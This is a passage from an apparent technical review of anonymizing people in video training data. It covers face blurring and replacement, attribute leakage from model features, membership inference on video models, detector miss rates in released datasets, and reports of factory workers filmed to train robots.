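Blurring faces lowered BLEU by 0.6 points in pre-training, 0.7 in translation training and 1.3 in both. Rust and colleagues conclude that a developer can pre-train on blurred faces from the web, then use clear faces of consenting signers for translation, and lose little. The scores support this, but they don't show that blurring is safer in pre-training than in translation training, because it lowered BLEURT by 0.7 points in pre-training and only 0.3 in translation training.

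Rust and colleagues suspect the loss might have been smaller if they had let the video network adapt to clear faces in the second stage instead of freezing it. However, the network started from weights trained on Kinetics, where people aren't blurred, so even the "blurred" version benefited from earlier training on clear faces. All the training and test clips also show the same man, and a network might learn to compensate for the blur by using habits of his that other signers don't share.

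BLEU may also hide the errors that matter most. If a network misses the raised eyebrows that mark a question and translates "Are you coming?" as "You are coming", most of the words are still right. Rust and colleagues didn't examine which mistakes the blurring caused.

The team also pre-trained on about 1,000 hours of web video with more than 2,500 signers, all with blurred faces, and tested the result on How2Sign, a set of studio recordings. When How2Sign was the only translation training data, pre-training on the web video gave a BLEU score of 11.7, compared with 7.0 for pre-training on How2Sign's own 80 hours. The team's best system, which had extra training with captions, scored 15.5, compared with the previous best of 12.4.

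That previous system used estimated positions of points on the face and body instead of pixels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blurring. The team didn't train an unblurred version at this scale. They also argue that such points are no safer than video. Enough accurate points on a face amount to a scan of its shape, which is a biometric identifier under some laws.

### Keeping the eyes and mouth

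SignMusketeers processes the face, the hands and the upper-body pose separately. Gueuwou and colleagues found that blurring the whole face hurt performance. When they greyed out everything except the eyes and mouth and then blurred the picture, the network performed about as well as with the whole face. They give no figures for either comparison.

The same group used this treatment in a larger system, *SHuBERT* (Gueuwou, Du and colleagues, 2024). They pre-trained it on 984 hours of signing, and it reached a BLEU of 16.2 on How2Sign, 0.7 points above Rust and colleagues' best. The eyes and mouth may have helped, but the two systems also differ in how they process the hands, what they predict during pre-training and which language model generates the English.

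A small experiment gives a rough idea of how much the face helps in sign-language translation. Without sign-language pre-training, a translation model that received only the hands and upper body scored 2.1, and adding the face raised the score to 2.4. Translations at this level were barely usable, and the face could matter much more or much less in a better system.

Neither paper reports whether a face recognizer could still identify the signers from their eyes and mouths.

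### Larger training runs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have pre-trained a video network on a larger anonymized collection. The largest collections are still the roughly 1,000 hours of signing and the 150,000 person-free Kinetics clips (about 400 hours at ten seconds each). Zhong and colleagues left the effect of adding more video to future research.

The nearest evidence comes from still pictures. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, trained an image network from scratch on 2.1 billion pictures with captions, hiding the faces in a different way each time. They then had each network classify unaltered pictures without further training:

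| Faces in training | Everyday objects (ImageNet) | Small pictures (CIFAR-100) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.8% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Blurred | 64.4% | 70.6% | 39.0% |
| One average colour | 64.8% | 72.7% | 35.5% |
| Black square | 64.4% | 72.0% | 32.9% |

Hiding faces made almost no difference on ImageNet. The traffic-sign scores varied much more, although hiding faces should hardly affect how well a network recognizes a stop sign. Differences of two or three points on the smaller tests may therefore be due to chance.

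These tests mostly involve objects, so they wouldn't show whether a network had become worse at understanding people. When the team trained smaller networks to match the pixels of a person to points on the body, hiding faces lowered the main score from 63.5 to between 61.0 and 61.7. The study used still pictures and left bodies visible, so it doesn't show what would happen to a video network trained at this scale without recognizable people.

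It does give a reason not to blur, because filling each face with its average colour was about as good for training and removes far more information. To avoid reconstructing real people's faces, the team tested privacy on numbers and letters. Software read 35% of the characters on lightly blurred number plates, and 88% after the team reversed the blur. When the team used one average colour, attempting the reversal did not make the characters more readable. The attack assumes that someone knows the exact blurring software and settings, which a dataset's published code may reveal. However, a flat colour would be a poor choice for sign language because it erases the mouth and eyes.

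At ReGenHuman's speed, replacing whole people in 1,000 hours of video at 15 frames per second would take about 37,000 to 55,000 hours on one graphics card. Rust and colleagues' longest pre-training run used 64 cards for about two weeks, or roughly 21,500 hours on one card, so anonymizing the video this way could take about twice as much computing time as training on it.

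## What trained models still learn about people

Suppose a developer trains a model on the anonymized factory clips and installs it in another plant, where it processes video of real workers. The model may be able to match a worker seen by one camera to the same worker seen by another. Its features may reveal attributes such as a worker's sex or skin colour. It may also retain traces of particular people in its training videos. Anonymizing those videos directly affects only the traces, because a model can learn to match people and recognize their attributes from images of people who don't exist.

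### The skill of recognizing strangers

Researchers train re-identification networks on pictures grouped by person, and the people don't have to be real. If one group shows a man in a green coat and another shows a woman with short grey hair, the network learns to tell people apart by their coats and hair, and it can do the same with real pedestrians.

Bharadwaj and colleagues got their mAP of 40.5% this way, by training on StablePrivacy's version of the pedestrian dataset MSMT17. Training on the original pictures set the upper limit, and StablePrivacy came closer to it than the other methods they tried. The table compares it with three other methods based on diffusion models:

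| Method | Anonymized people matched to their originals (mAP) | Real pedestrians matched after training on anonymized ones (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose and inpainting guidance, frame by frame | 8.5% | 19.7% |
| RAD | 15.5% | 31.2% |
| StablePrivacy | 20.4% | 40.5% |
| Simple baseline with AnimateDiff's motion module | 21.5% | 36.7% |

Networks learned less from the methods that hid people better. When the team removed the part of StablePrivacy that carries over clothing type and colour, the trained network's score fell from 40.5% to 21.1%. Much of the network's skill therefore came from the same clothing details that weaken the anonymization. When the team instead removed the memory of the previous frame, which keeps the invented person's appearance steady, the score fell to 34.6%.

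The set-up probably helped too. MSMT17 consists of separate pictures, and the team joined all the pictures of each person into a single sequence before anonymizing them, so StablePrivacy's memory could keep the invented person's look consistent across cameras. A builder who doesn't know which clips show the same person can't do this. That person might then look different in each clip, and the network might learn less.

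On MARS, a dataset of continuous video, training on StablePrivacy's output lowered Rank-1 by only about three percentage points compared with training on the original data. Training on DeepPrivacy2's output also worked surprisingly well, with a Rank-1 of 83.5%, even though the people it generates change from frame to frame. The team suggests that the network learned to tell people apart by consistent flaws in the generated images, and that the older, lower-quality pictures in MARS may have made the task easier.

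Flaws in the training images can't fully explain the result. The test used images of real pedestrians, which don't have those flaws, so a network that relied on them should have done badly. The network may instead have learned to use features that DeepPrivacy2 largely keeps, such as build and posture, because the clothes kept changing and were no help.

A model trained on anonymized footage can therefore still learn to track other people, even when the people in the footage are protected. Blurring faces doesn't prevent this either. Dietlmeier and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy only slightly, and that retraining on blurred pictures recovered more than half of the loss, though they also tested on blurred pictures. A builder could make training harder by withholding the labels that show which clips belong to the same person, but a tracker can still group the frames within each clip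 automatically.

### Reading attributes from a frozen model

Companies often store a video's features so that they can search or analyze it later without running the model again. Anyone who gets the features can train a small classifier to read private attributes from them. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *Privacy Beyond Pixels*, used one with two layers. Leaving out the constants, it calculates

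scores = W₂ · max(0, W₁ · h)

where h is the list of features for a clip and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. The max sets negative values to zero. As in linear probing, the video model itself stays frozen.

The team trained the classifier on VISPR, a collection of Flickr photographs labelled with private attributes, and repeated each photograph to make a motionless clip. The seven attributes they used were skin colour, gender, a complete face, a partial face, partial nudity, personal relationships, and social relationships. The score is the average precision, averaged over the seven attributes. The older video network I3D scored 63.6, the more recent VideoMAE-B scored 70.5, and the much larger VideoMAEv2-G scored 75.7.

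More capable models thus revealed more. But these benchmarks generally label only whether an attribute is visible, so a classifier can score well on "gender" by detecting that someone is clearly in view, without distinguishing women from men. The scores don't show how accurately an attacker could determine a particular worker's sex or skin colour.

### Removing attributes from the features

Fioresi and colleagues also developed SPLAVU, a method that alters the features instead of the video. It adds a small network, the adapter, after the frozen video model. The adapter takes the features h and returns an altered list A(h) of the same length. Training minimizes

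L = 100 · |A(h) − h|² + L_task − L_match

The first term keeps the altered features close to the originals so they remain useful for tasks outside the adapter's training. L_task is the error on the adapter's training tasks: naming actions, finding when they occur, and detecting unusual events.

L_match is the privacy term, and it needs no attribute labels. The team takes two frames from the same video and repeats each to make a motionless clip. L_match is low when the two clips' features are similar to each other but different from those of clips from other videos. Because of the minus sign, training raises L_match, which removes from the features whatever the two frames have in common. Two frames of the factory clip share the woman's hair, skin and jacket, but her hands are in different positions. Both frames also show the bench, so the adapter tends to remove information about the scene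 too, unless a task needs it.

All three terms are necessary. Without L_task, action recognition fell to 4.7%, and without L_match, the attribute score stayed the same. Without the term that keeps the features close to the originals, the adapter still worked for action recognition, the only task it was trained on in this experiment, but its score for finding when actions occur fell from 60.8 to 3.8.

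The adapter reduced the attribute score by 35% with I3D, from 63.6 to 41.1, and by about 29% with both VideoMAE-B and V-JEPA. Most task scores fell by about 1% or less, and the largest loss was 2.6%, for anomaly detection with I3D.

The protection was much weaker on real video. On two sets of action clips with attribute labels, the score fell only from 76.4 to 70.5 and from 75.9 to 69.6. Random guessing would score about 58 or 59, so the adapter removed about a third of the margin above chance. The VISPR test may overstate the protection because it uses the same kind of motionless clip that L_match targets.

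An attacker with full access to the adapter may also reverse the changes. When the team tested this, the attribute scores rose to 73.7 and 72.6, close to those for the original features. An attacker who had only pairs of original and altered features recovered the actions but did no better than chance on the attributes. The team considers full access unrealistic in most deployments, but a developer who publishes the adapter along with the model would give attackers that access.

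### Gait and gender in the features

The same study tested whether the features identify people by their walk. The team searched CASIA-B, a gait collection of 124 people, using VideoMAE-B's features without further training. The search found the right person 69.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% by guessing. Clothing may have helped, since several clips of one person can show the same outfit. Even so, a model for recognizing actions could match people without having trained on identity labels.

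The adapter lowered this to 53.5%. Without the term that keeps the features close to the originals, it fell to 26.7%, but that version failed on unfamiliar tasks. An action model needs movement, so removing gait while keeping the action is as difficult in features as in skeletons.

Attributes can also distort a model's predictions. Fioresi and colleagues built a training set in which men appeared in 95% of the clips for every action except brushing hair, for which women appeared in 95%. A model can then use "woman" as a shortcut for "brushing hair". On a test set with a different balance, the trained model recognized 56.2% of the men's actions but 46.8% of the women's. The adapter reduced this gap from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. When the team reversed the sexes, the gap shrank only from 5.0 to 4.0 points.

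They also used recordings of 18 older people at home, where the imbalance was natural. In these recordings, the gap fell from 5.8 to 3.5 points. Women's scores rose by 1.4 points and men's fell by 0.9, so the gap narrowed partly because results for men got worse. With so few people, the unusual habits of one or two could also affect the gap.

In factory footage where mostly women fit cables and mostly men drive forklifts, a model could learn the same kind of shortcut. Replacing workers with people of randomly chosen sex might break the link between sex and task. A generator that follows captions would preserve the link, and one that follows stereotypes could strengthen it.

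### Filters trained against an attribute classifier

Earlier researchers tried to remove attributes from the video itself. They trained a filter to redraw every frame so that an action recognizer would still succeed on the result but an attribute classifier would fail. VITA (2020) uses attribute labels to train the filter. SPAct (2022) and TeD-SPAD (2023) instead reduce the information that frames of the same video share, and SPLAVU later applied that idea to features.

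Fioresi and colleagues compared these filters with simpler treatments and with their own adapter, using I3D each time:

| Treatment | Attribute score (lower is better) | Actions recognized (UCF101) | Finding when actions occur (THUMOS14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 90.3% | 25.3 |
| Resolution halved | 55.6 | 81.8% | 16.9 |
| People blurred | 58.7 | 83.9% | 17.7 |
| People blacked out | 56.4 | 68.6% | 15.7 |
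| VITA | 54.7 | 75.8% | 16.1 |
| SPAct | 55.6 | 75.8% | 16.2 |
| TeD-SPAD | 52.3 | 76.6% | 17.3 |
| SPLAVU's adapter | 41.1 | 90.1% | 24.9 |

The trained filters do poorly here. Halving the resolution gave the same attribute score as SPAct, with action accuracy six points higher. The adapter beats all of them, but its developers ran the comparison, and the other teams might have tuned their own filters better.

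The attribute score is also a crude measure of what a treatment hides. Blacking people out lowered it by only about seven points, even though little skin or hair could have remained visible. The detector may have missed some people, and the classifier can also predict attributes from the surroundings.

A filter produces altered video that a builder could release, although the video usually looks unnatural and suits only the task the filter was trained for. The adapter protects only the features, so someone still has to run the model on the original video. A factory could do that itself and send the developer only the altered features. But SPLAVU produces one list of numbers per clip, which works for naming an action but can't show a robot where each finger goes. The team leaves tasks that need detail from each part of the picture, such as outlining objects, to future work.

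### When the attribute belongs to an invented person

Full-body replacement leaves many attributes readable, since a realistic invented woman has a visible face, skin colour and sex. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore reject tests that check whether attributes are readable, because these tests rate a convincing invented face worse than a black square even if the face resembles nobody. A replacement reveals the attributes of the person filmed only if its own attributes predict them, as many of those in ReGenHuman's replacements did in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

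Some facts about real people remain visible after a generator replaces those people with invented ones. For example, one label in the standard test is whether a video shows a personal relationship. If two workers embrace and the generator copies their poses, the invented workers embrace too. Anyone who can identify the real pair from their bench or shift then learns that they embraced.

A network can learn the visual differences between men and women from real or invented people, then use them to identify the sex of a real worker in a new video. A developer who wants to prevent this has to measure which personal attributes can be predicted from the network's features after training. Every model in Fioresi and colleagues' study had trained on videos of real people, so their results don't show whether anonymizing the training data would reduce what the features reveal. Zhong and colleagues'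 networks would be good ones to test because they were pre-trained without real people in view.

### Traces of the training videos

A model can also reveal which videos it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a video and tries to work out whether it was in the training set. Researchers usually score these attacks by AUC, which here measures how well the attack ranks training videos above others. Random guessing scores 50%.

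In *VidLeaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that generate video from text. The attacker uses public software to caption the target video, then gives the caption to the model several times. Two signs suggest that the model trained on the video: some generated frames closely resemble the video's key frames, and the generated scenes are unusually consistent across attempts.

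The team took the training videos from one collection and the other videos from another, so an attack might succeed just by telling the collections apart. To check this, they trained a classifier on the videos alone, without using the generator at all:

| Model | Attack with no example videos | Attack trained on labelled examples | Classifier that never used the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 82.9% | 93.5% | 68.4% |
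| Mira | 77.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| InstructVideo | 97.0% | 98.0% | 75.3% |

The trained attack did far better than the classifier on InstructVideo and AnimateDiff, which is good evidence of memorization. For Mira, differences between the collections could explain most of the result. Wang and colleagues point out that the attack worked worst on Mira, where the collections differed most, so those differences can't explain the overall pattern.

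AUC is also a poor measure of how confidently an attacker can claim that a model was trained on a particular video. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of videos outside the training set, the attack with no examples detected 62% of InstructVideo's training videos, but only 13% of AnimateDiff's and 5% of Mira's.

Models that describe or answer questions about videos appear to reveal less. *Vid-SME* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2025) tests whether a video was in such a model's training data by measuring how uncertain the model's predictions are when the video is played forwards and backwards. A model tends to be more confident about a training video than about other videos when they are played forwards, and to lose more confidence when the frames are reversed. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities, which public services often hide.

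The attack reached an AUC of 84% on one model, but the videos that model had trained on averaged 160 seconds, while the others averaged 934. When both groups came from the same dataset, the best AUC was 54.8%, barely better than guessing. That result is probably the best guide to how much these models reveal about individual videos, although a model trained longer on fewer clips might reveal more.

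In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify a model's training videos using only its text output. They asked LLaVA-Video-7B to describe each video at a low and a high temperature (a setting that controls how random the wording is). They expected the description of a training video to drift further from its reference caption as the temperature rose. Combining this drift with the video's length and amount of movement gave an AUC of 68%. The team matched the training and non-training videos by length, but the two groups came from different datasets.

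### Whether anonymized training data would help

None of these three teams attacked a model that had trained on anonymized video. Li and colleagues applied motion blur, but to the attacker's copy of the video, and the attack became harder but still worked. Wang and colleagues tested one defence, small random changes to the generator's settings, which made almost no difference. They also suggest removing duplicates from the training data and using differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, though they consider it too resource-intensive for large generators.

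Replacing people may not stop such an attack if the rooms stay the same. Wang and colleagues' consistency signal relies mainly on the background's stability. When they measured the main subject's stability instead, the AUC on AnimateDiff fell from 71–83% to 63–74%, depending on the attacker's resources. An attacker with the original factory clip might therefore need only the benches to detect that a model had trained on the anonymized version. That would reveal that the woman's clip was in the dataset, which matters if the dataset is about, say, workplace injuries.

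A proper test would split one collection of clips in half at random and anonymize both halves. Researchers would train one model on the original version of the first half and another on its anonymized version, then attack both models with the original clips from both halves. The random split would remove the differences between collections that complicate the existing results.

Some models even reproduce their training videos. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) gives examples of RaMViD, a video generator, reproducing clips from the action dataset UCF101 without any prompt. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) describes generators that copy by combining a memorized person or object with a memorized background. According to that paper, video generators may be especially prone to copying because they often train on less data than image generators, and copying can raise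 common quality scores.

Anonymization has a clear advantage here, even without a direct test. A model can't reproduce the pixels of the woman's face if every stage of its training used only altered clips and none of those pixels remained in them. At worst, it would reproduce the invented worker, along with the real bench, the screen and anything the mask missed.

The invented worker might also resemble a real person in the generator's own training data, a possibility that Sun and colleagues leave open for ReGenHuman. Their system builds on the video generator Wan. According to Wang and colleagues, Wan's training videos are proprietary or undisclosed, so outside researchers can't search them for the factory worker's new face.

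## Anonymization in released datasets and commercial video collection

Builders of well-known first-person and driving datasets mostly use the simplest method, which is to blur faces and number plates and leave the rest of each person visible. A search can still find most people after face blurring. Dataset papers and company pages usually name the tool a builder ran but rarely report how many people stayed recognizable. An audit can count them, and news reports can reveal practices that companies don't publish, though only in the places reporters reached.

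### Consent and blurring in research datasets

*Ego4D*, a public collection of 3,000 hours of first-person video, combined blurring with consent. According to the University of Bristol's *Egocentric computer vision*, the camera wearers chose activities from a list, gave informed consent, and could review their videos and delete any part. Researchers then went through the footage and blurred number plates, phone messages, addresses on envelopes and faces the camera had caught by accident. The consent covered the participants, so people who walked past depended on the blurring for their privacy.

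Some of that work was automatic. The vendor brighter AI says in *brighter Redact Enables World-Leading Computer Vision Research by Facebook, Carnegie Mellon University* that it supplied software to what appears to be the same project. The universities ran it on their own servers before anyone reviewed the videos or shared them with partners. The company says the software removed "the vast majority" of identifying information, which is a sales claim rather than a measurement.

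Project Aria, Meta's research programme for camera glasses, took more care with its Aria Everyday Activities dataset. Everyone in it is an actor who agreed to be filmed, and the team used human annotation to blur faces and number plates. Annotating by hand works for staged scenes but is impractical for a million hours of footage.

For other Aria recordings, Meta uses its automatic tool, EgoBlur, which runs when a recording enters the company's system, before researchers get access (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023, *EgoBlur*). The team chose blurring over replacement because nobody had tested replacement extensively on real first-person video.

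Driving datasets include people who had no chance to consent to being filmed. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) describes how three of these datasets were anonymized. Argoverse 2 blurs faces and plates, and A2D2 blurs plates and whole heads. nuScenes uses face and plate detectors at a sensitive setting, then keeps only detections that overlap a known object in the scene. Local policy required *SydneyScapes* (2025), an Australian dataset, to be anonymized before publication. Its builders blurred the plates but replaced the faces with generated ones, using the original DeepPrivacy.

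Older web video datasets, such as Kinetics, show people unaltered, so Zhong and colleagues had to remove the people from the footage before pre-training.

### What a small miss rate adds up to

Raina and colleagues measured how many of the hand-marked faces EgoBlur detected in recordings from Aria glasses and in CCV2, a collection of videos of people from seven countries.

| Footage | Faces found |
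|---|---|
| CCV2 | 99.8% |
| Aria, colour camera | 93.8% |
| Aria, greyscale cameras | 89.9% |
| Aria colour, poor light | 85.4% |
| Aria colour, face cut off by the edge of the picture | 43.0% |

On CCV2, the rate hardly varied with age, gender or skin tone. Anonymization is weakest at the edge of the picture. In first-person footage from a factory, a colleague at the next bench would often be half out of view, and half a face can be enough for someone who knows her to recognize her.

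The expected number of missed faces is the number of visible faces multiplied by the miss rate. A collection the size of Ego4D has about 324 million frames at 30 frames per second. If one frame in ten shows a face, a tool that finds 93.8% of faces misses about 2 million, and one that finds 99.8% still misses about 65,000.

What matters for privacy is how many people have at least one clear frame. If a face is visible in n frames and the tool finds it in each with probability r, the chance of at least one miss is

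1 − rⁿ

A colleague in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, so n is 300. Even with r at 99.8%, the chance of at least one miss is 45%, and with r at 93.8% a miss is practically certain. The formula assumes that misses are independent, but they aren't, because a detector that fails on a dark or half-hidden face will probably fail on the next frame too. Fewer people are therefore exposed than the formula predicts, but each of them is exposed for longer. Raina and colleagues counted faces rather than people, so their results don't show how many people a blurred recording exposes.

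A detection rate also holds only for the kind of footage in the test. Buettner and colleagues tested EgoBlur on 300 hand-marked frames from a car and a small vehicle on a cycle lane. They counted a face as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of the marked box. At its default setting, EgoBlur protected 42.7% of the faces and blurred 3 places by mistake. At a more sensitive setting, it protected 59.9% and blurred 148 places by mistake. Their own tool protected 97.1%, with 149 mistakes.

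The comparison puts EgoBlur at a disadvantage because Meta designed it for glasses, not for distant pedestrians or drivers behind a windscreen, and because the team had adjusted its own tool on these recordings. But builders do apply tools to cameras they weren't made for. On its *EgoBlur* page, Meta advises users to pick the version that matches their device, and the evaluations it lists for the second version use Aria footage and CCV2. Anyone running it on GoPro video would have to measure the miss rate again.

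### The CommonPool audit

The largest audit of missed faces covers pictures, not video. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned pictures from the web. From this sample, they estimated that the face detector missed real human faces in at least 100 million pictures across the whole set.

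That is under 1% of the pictures, about what one would expect from the builders' own tests, in which their detector found 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.8% for a commercial service from Amazon. Hong and colleagues got a similar result from a smaller count in the audit. They found 139 pictures that showed a face and came with a full name and a reference to the person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The detector had marked a face in only 119 of them, so the other 20 show a clear face alongside the name and the sensitive detail.

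CommonPool's face blurring is also optional. The dataset lists web addresses and the position of each detected face, and a program downloads the pictures and blurs the faces on the user's own computer. With blurring turned off, the list of positions works as an index of faces. A web video dataset could use the same design, but this would leave anonymization to the people it is supposed to guard against.

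The builders noticed that models trained on the blurred pictures could still classify race and gender much better than chance. They suggested that the models used cues outside the face, or that the blurring had missed some faces. The audit confirms that the blurring missed many faces, but doesn't show how much those faces contributed to the models' accuracy.

### First-person video for robots

Robot developers now buy far more first-person video than Ego4D contains. Yi Yuqin (易玉琴, 2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, she sells herself to robots") that Nvidia trained its robot model GR00T 2 on more than 400,000 hours of such video, along with other data. As Nvidia increased the first-person footage from none to the full amount, the robot's average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

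Much of this footage comes from factories. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. Her employer had told her to wear a GoPro for the third time, and she learned from the reporter that the recordings would train robots. Objectways, a company in the same town, collects such video and sells it to AI developers.

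Other reports describe the same thing elsewhere in India. The Wire carries openDemocracy's interviews with 20 workers from two factories near Delhi who wore head cameras without being told why. According to GoodElectronics, a Guardian investigation found that many workers didn't fully know how companies would use the recordings or that the recordings could be sold. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of workers wear cameras. These reports establish that factories have recorded people without explaining why, but not what share of workers this happened to, because the reporters didn't interview a random sample.

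Yi describes a garment factory in China where nearly everyone wears a head camera for an extra 10 yuan (a little over a dollar) an hour. The Chinese retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of video within two years, with up to 600,000 people recording. In the United States, the robot maker Figure pays people to film their housework, and its founder says they have uploaded 37.5 million clips. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, pays contributors to record tasks with a small wearable camera. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours in its first month of testing (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). If one frame in ten shows a face, even EgoBlur's best detection rate would leave more than 20 million unblurred images of faces in that month's footage.

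The collectors publish little about anonymization. Memories.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers the people who use its services, but does not mention face blurring or bystanders in users' videos. It is a general policy from July, so the terms for contributors or buyers may cover both. Yi lists the steps between recording and sale as transfer, cleaning, labelling and quality checks. "Cleaning" could include blurring or mean only removing unusable clips. The vendor of *Egocentric Video Dataset*, which has more than 228,000 hours of video, offers in a listing on Amazon's marketplace to review privacy requirements before delivery. Any anonymization would then happen at the end of the process and depend on what the buyer asks for.

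Pronto, an Indian company that sends workers to people's homes, has recorded their work to train AI. SFLC.in's *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI* warns that Pronto's face blurring could fail. Customers can reportedly opt out, but SFLC.in found it unclear whether the workers can.

Even when faces are blurred, someone can still identify the wearer from the camera's movement. EgoBlur's newer tool blurs the video in an Aria recording but copies the motion-sensor and eye-tracker data unchanged, and the motion sensors record the wearer's head movements directly.

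Companies can avoid filming bystanders by staging the work. Objectways, for example, has employees film themselves chopping onions and folding towels in a mock three-bedroom home. However, Memories.ai's chief executive says customers increasingly want a wider range of workplaces and tasks, which one mock kitchen can't provide.

### Who sees the footage before blurring

Someone usually has to watch this video. A Chinese platform accepted and paid for only 20-odd minutes of the half hour of chores Yi recorded, because it checks recordings for blocked views and incomplete tasks. An Nvidia director told Shao that human review is essential where hands make subtle movements or objects are partly hidden. If a company waits until just before delivery to blur the video, its reviewers and labellers see the unblurred version, including any colleagues and family members in it.

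Human reviewers may see private moments in footage from consumer smart glasses. In March, Fortune (2026) described a news report and a federal lawsuit over Meta's glasses. According to both, Meta sends users' footage to workers overseas, who reportedly saw people undressing and sensitive financial documents. The wearers had opted into sharing data for AI training, but the people filmed undressing may not have known that.

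The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and they don't show how often reviewers saw such scenes. In the scenes described, face blurring would have left the bodies visible and the documents readable. In its Aria research programme, the same company blurs recordings before researchers can open them.

### When the face is what researchers need

Blurring the face would make some medical videos useless, because the face holds the information they were recorded to capture. A drooping mouth, for example, can be a sign of a stroke. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 project on hiding identity in facial videos for stroke triage.

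In developmental research, Hadera and colleagues replace the faces in videos of infants so that they can share the recordings without losing the babies' gaze and expressions. To measure what this preserves, they ran 46 videos, before and after anonymization, through software that locates people and their joints. A score of 100 means that the result for the anonymized video matches the one for the original.

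| Treatment of the face | Face and body points | Body points only |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | 18.1 | 38.4 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 79.1 | 92.3 |
| BLANKET | 97.2 | 97.7 |

The rectangle covered only the face, but the software also lost track of the arms and legs. Babies often lie on their backs in poses that such software rarely encounters, and with the face covered, it mixed up their limbs or failed to interpret the scene. The team didn't test blurring, which might disrupt the tracking less.

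Anonymization preserved expressions less well than these scores suggest. An automatic classifier assigned the same emotion label before and after anonymization in 51% of frames with BLANKET and 27% with DeepPrivacy2. The classifier may be unreliable on babies, but a doctor who needed the expressions would want better evidence that they were preserved. The privacy protection is also uncertain because the team's face recognizer works poorly on infants.

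Blurring faces is enough for most medical footage. In Sun and colleagues' question-answering test on general medical videos, blurring didn't measurably lower the score, and replacing faces lowered it by less than one percentage point. Replacement is worth the extra work when the task depends on information in the face.

### What processing costs

Sun and colleagues report that ReGenHuman takes about two minutes to generate five seconds of video on one graphics card, or 24 hours for an hour of footage. If those are the 49-frame clips from their experiments, the video has about ten frames per second, and an hour of footage at 30 frames per second would take about 73 hours. The table converts the published speeds of several methods to the time for one hour of video at 30 frames per second. The graphics cards and picture sizes differ between methods, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

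| Method | Processing time on one card |
|---|---|
| EgoBlur, finding faces | 0.6 hours |
| BLANKET, replacing faces | About 1 hour |
| ReGenHuman, replacing people | 24 to 73 hours |
| Buettner and colleagues, blurring faces and plates | 90 hours |
| Buettner and colleagues, generating new faces | 210 hours |

According to Yi, footage from portable cameras sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour in China. Assuming a GPU rents for 7 yuan an hour, which is probably low, finding the faces with EgoBlur adds about 4 yuan to the cost of each hour of footage. ReGenHuman adds at least 168 yuan, which could be more than the footage sells for.

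Some buyers already pay more than that for preparation. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimates that preparing an hour of footage costs 500 to 700 yuan and recording it costs about 100. The estimate must be for a more elaborate product than the footage in Yi's price range, perhaps one with detailed labels made for one customer. Replacing the people in such footage would add a quarter to a third to the preparation cost if ReGenHuman needs 24 hours per hour of video, and roughly 70% to 100% if it needs 73.

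Cost therefore explains why builders don't replace whole people in cheap footage. It doesn't explain why they blur faces instead of swapping them, since BLANKET swaps faces in close to real time. Speed isn't EgoBlur's only attraction either, because the careful blurring by Buettner and colleagues takes longer than ReGenHuman and protects far more faces on the street. A builder of first-person video could save most of the expense by regenerating only the stretches in which somebody else appears. If those make up a tenth of the footage, ReGenHuman would take 2.4 hours instead of 24. The software would have to leave the wearer's hands unchanged in those stretches, because the robot developer is paying for footage of the hands.
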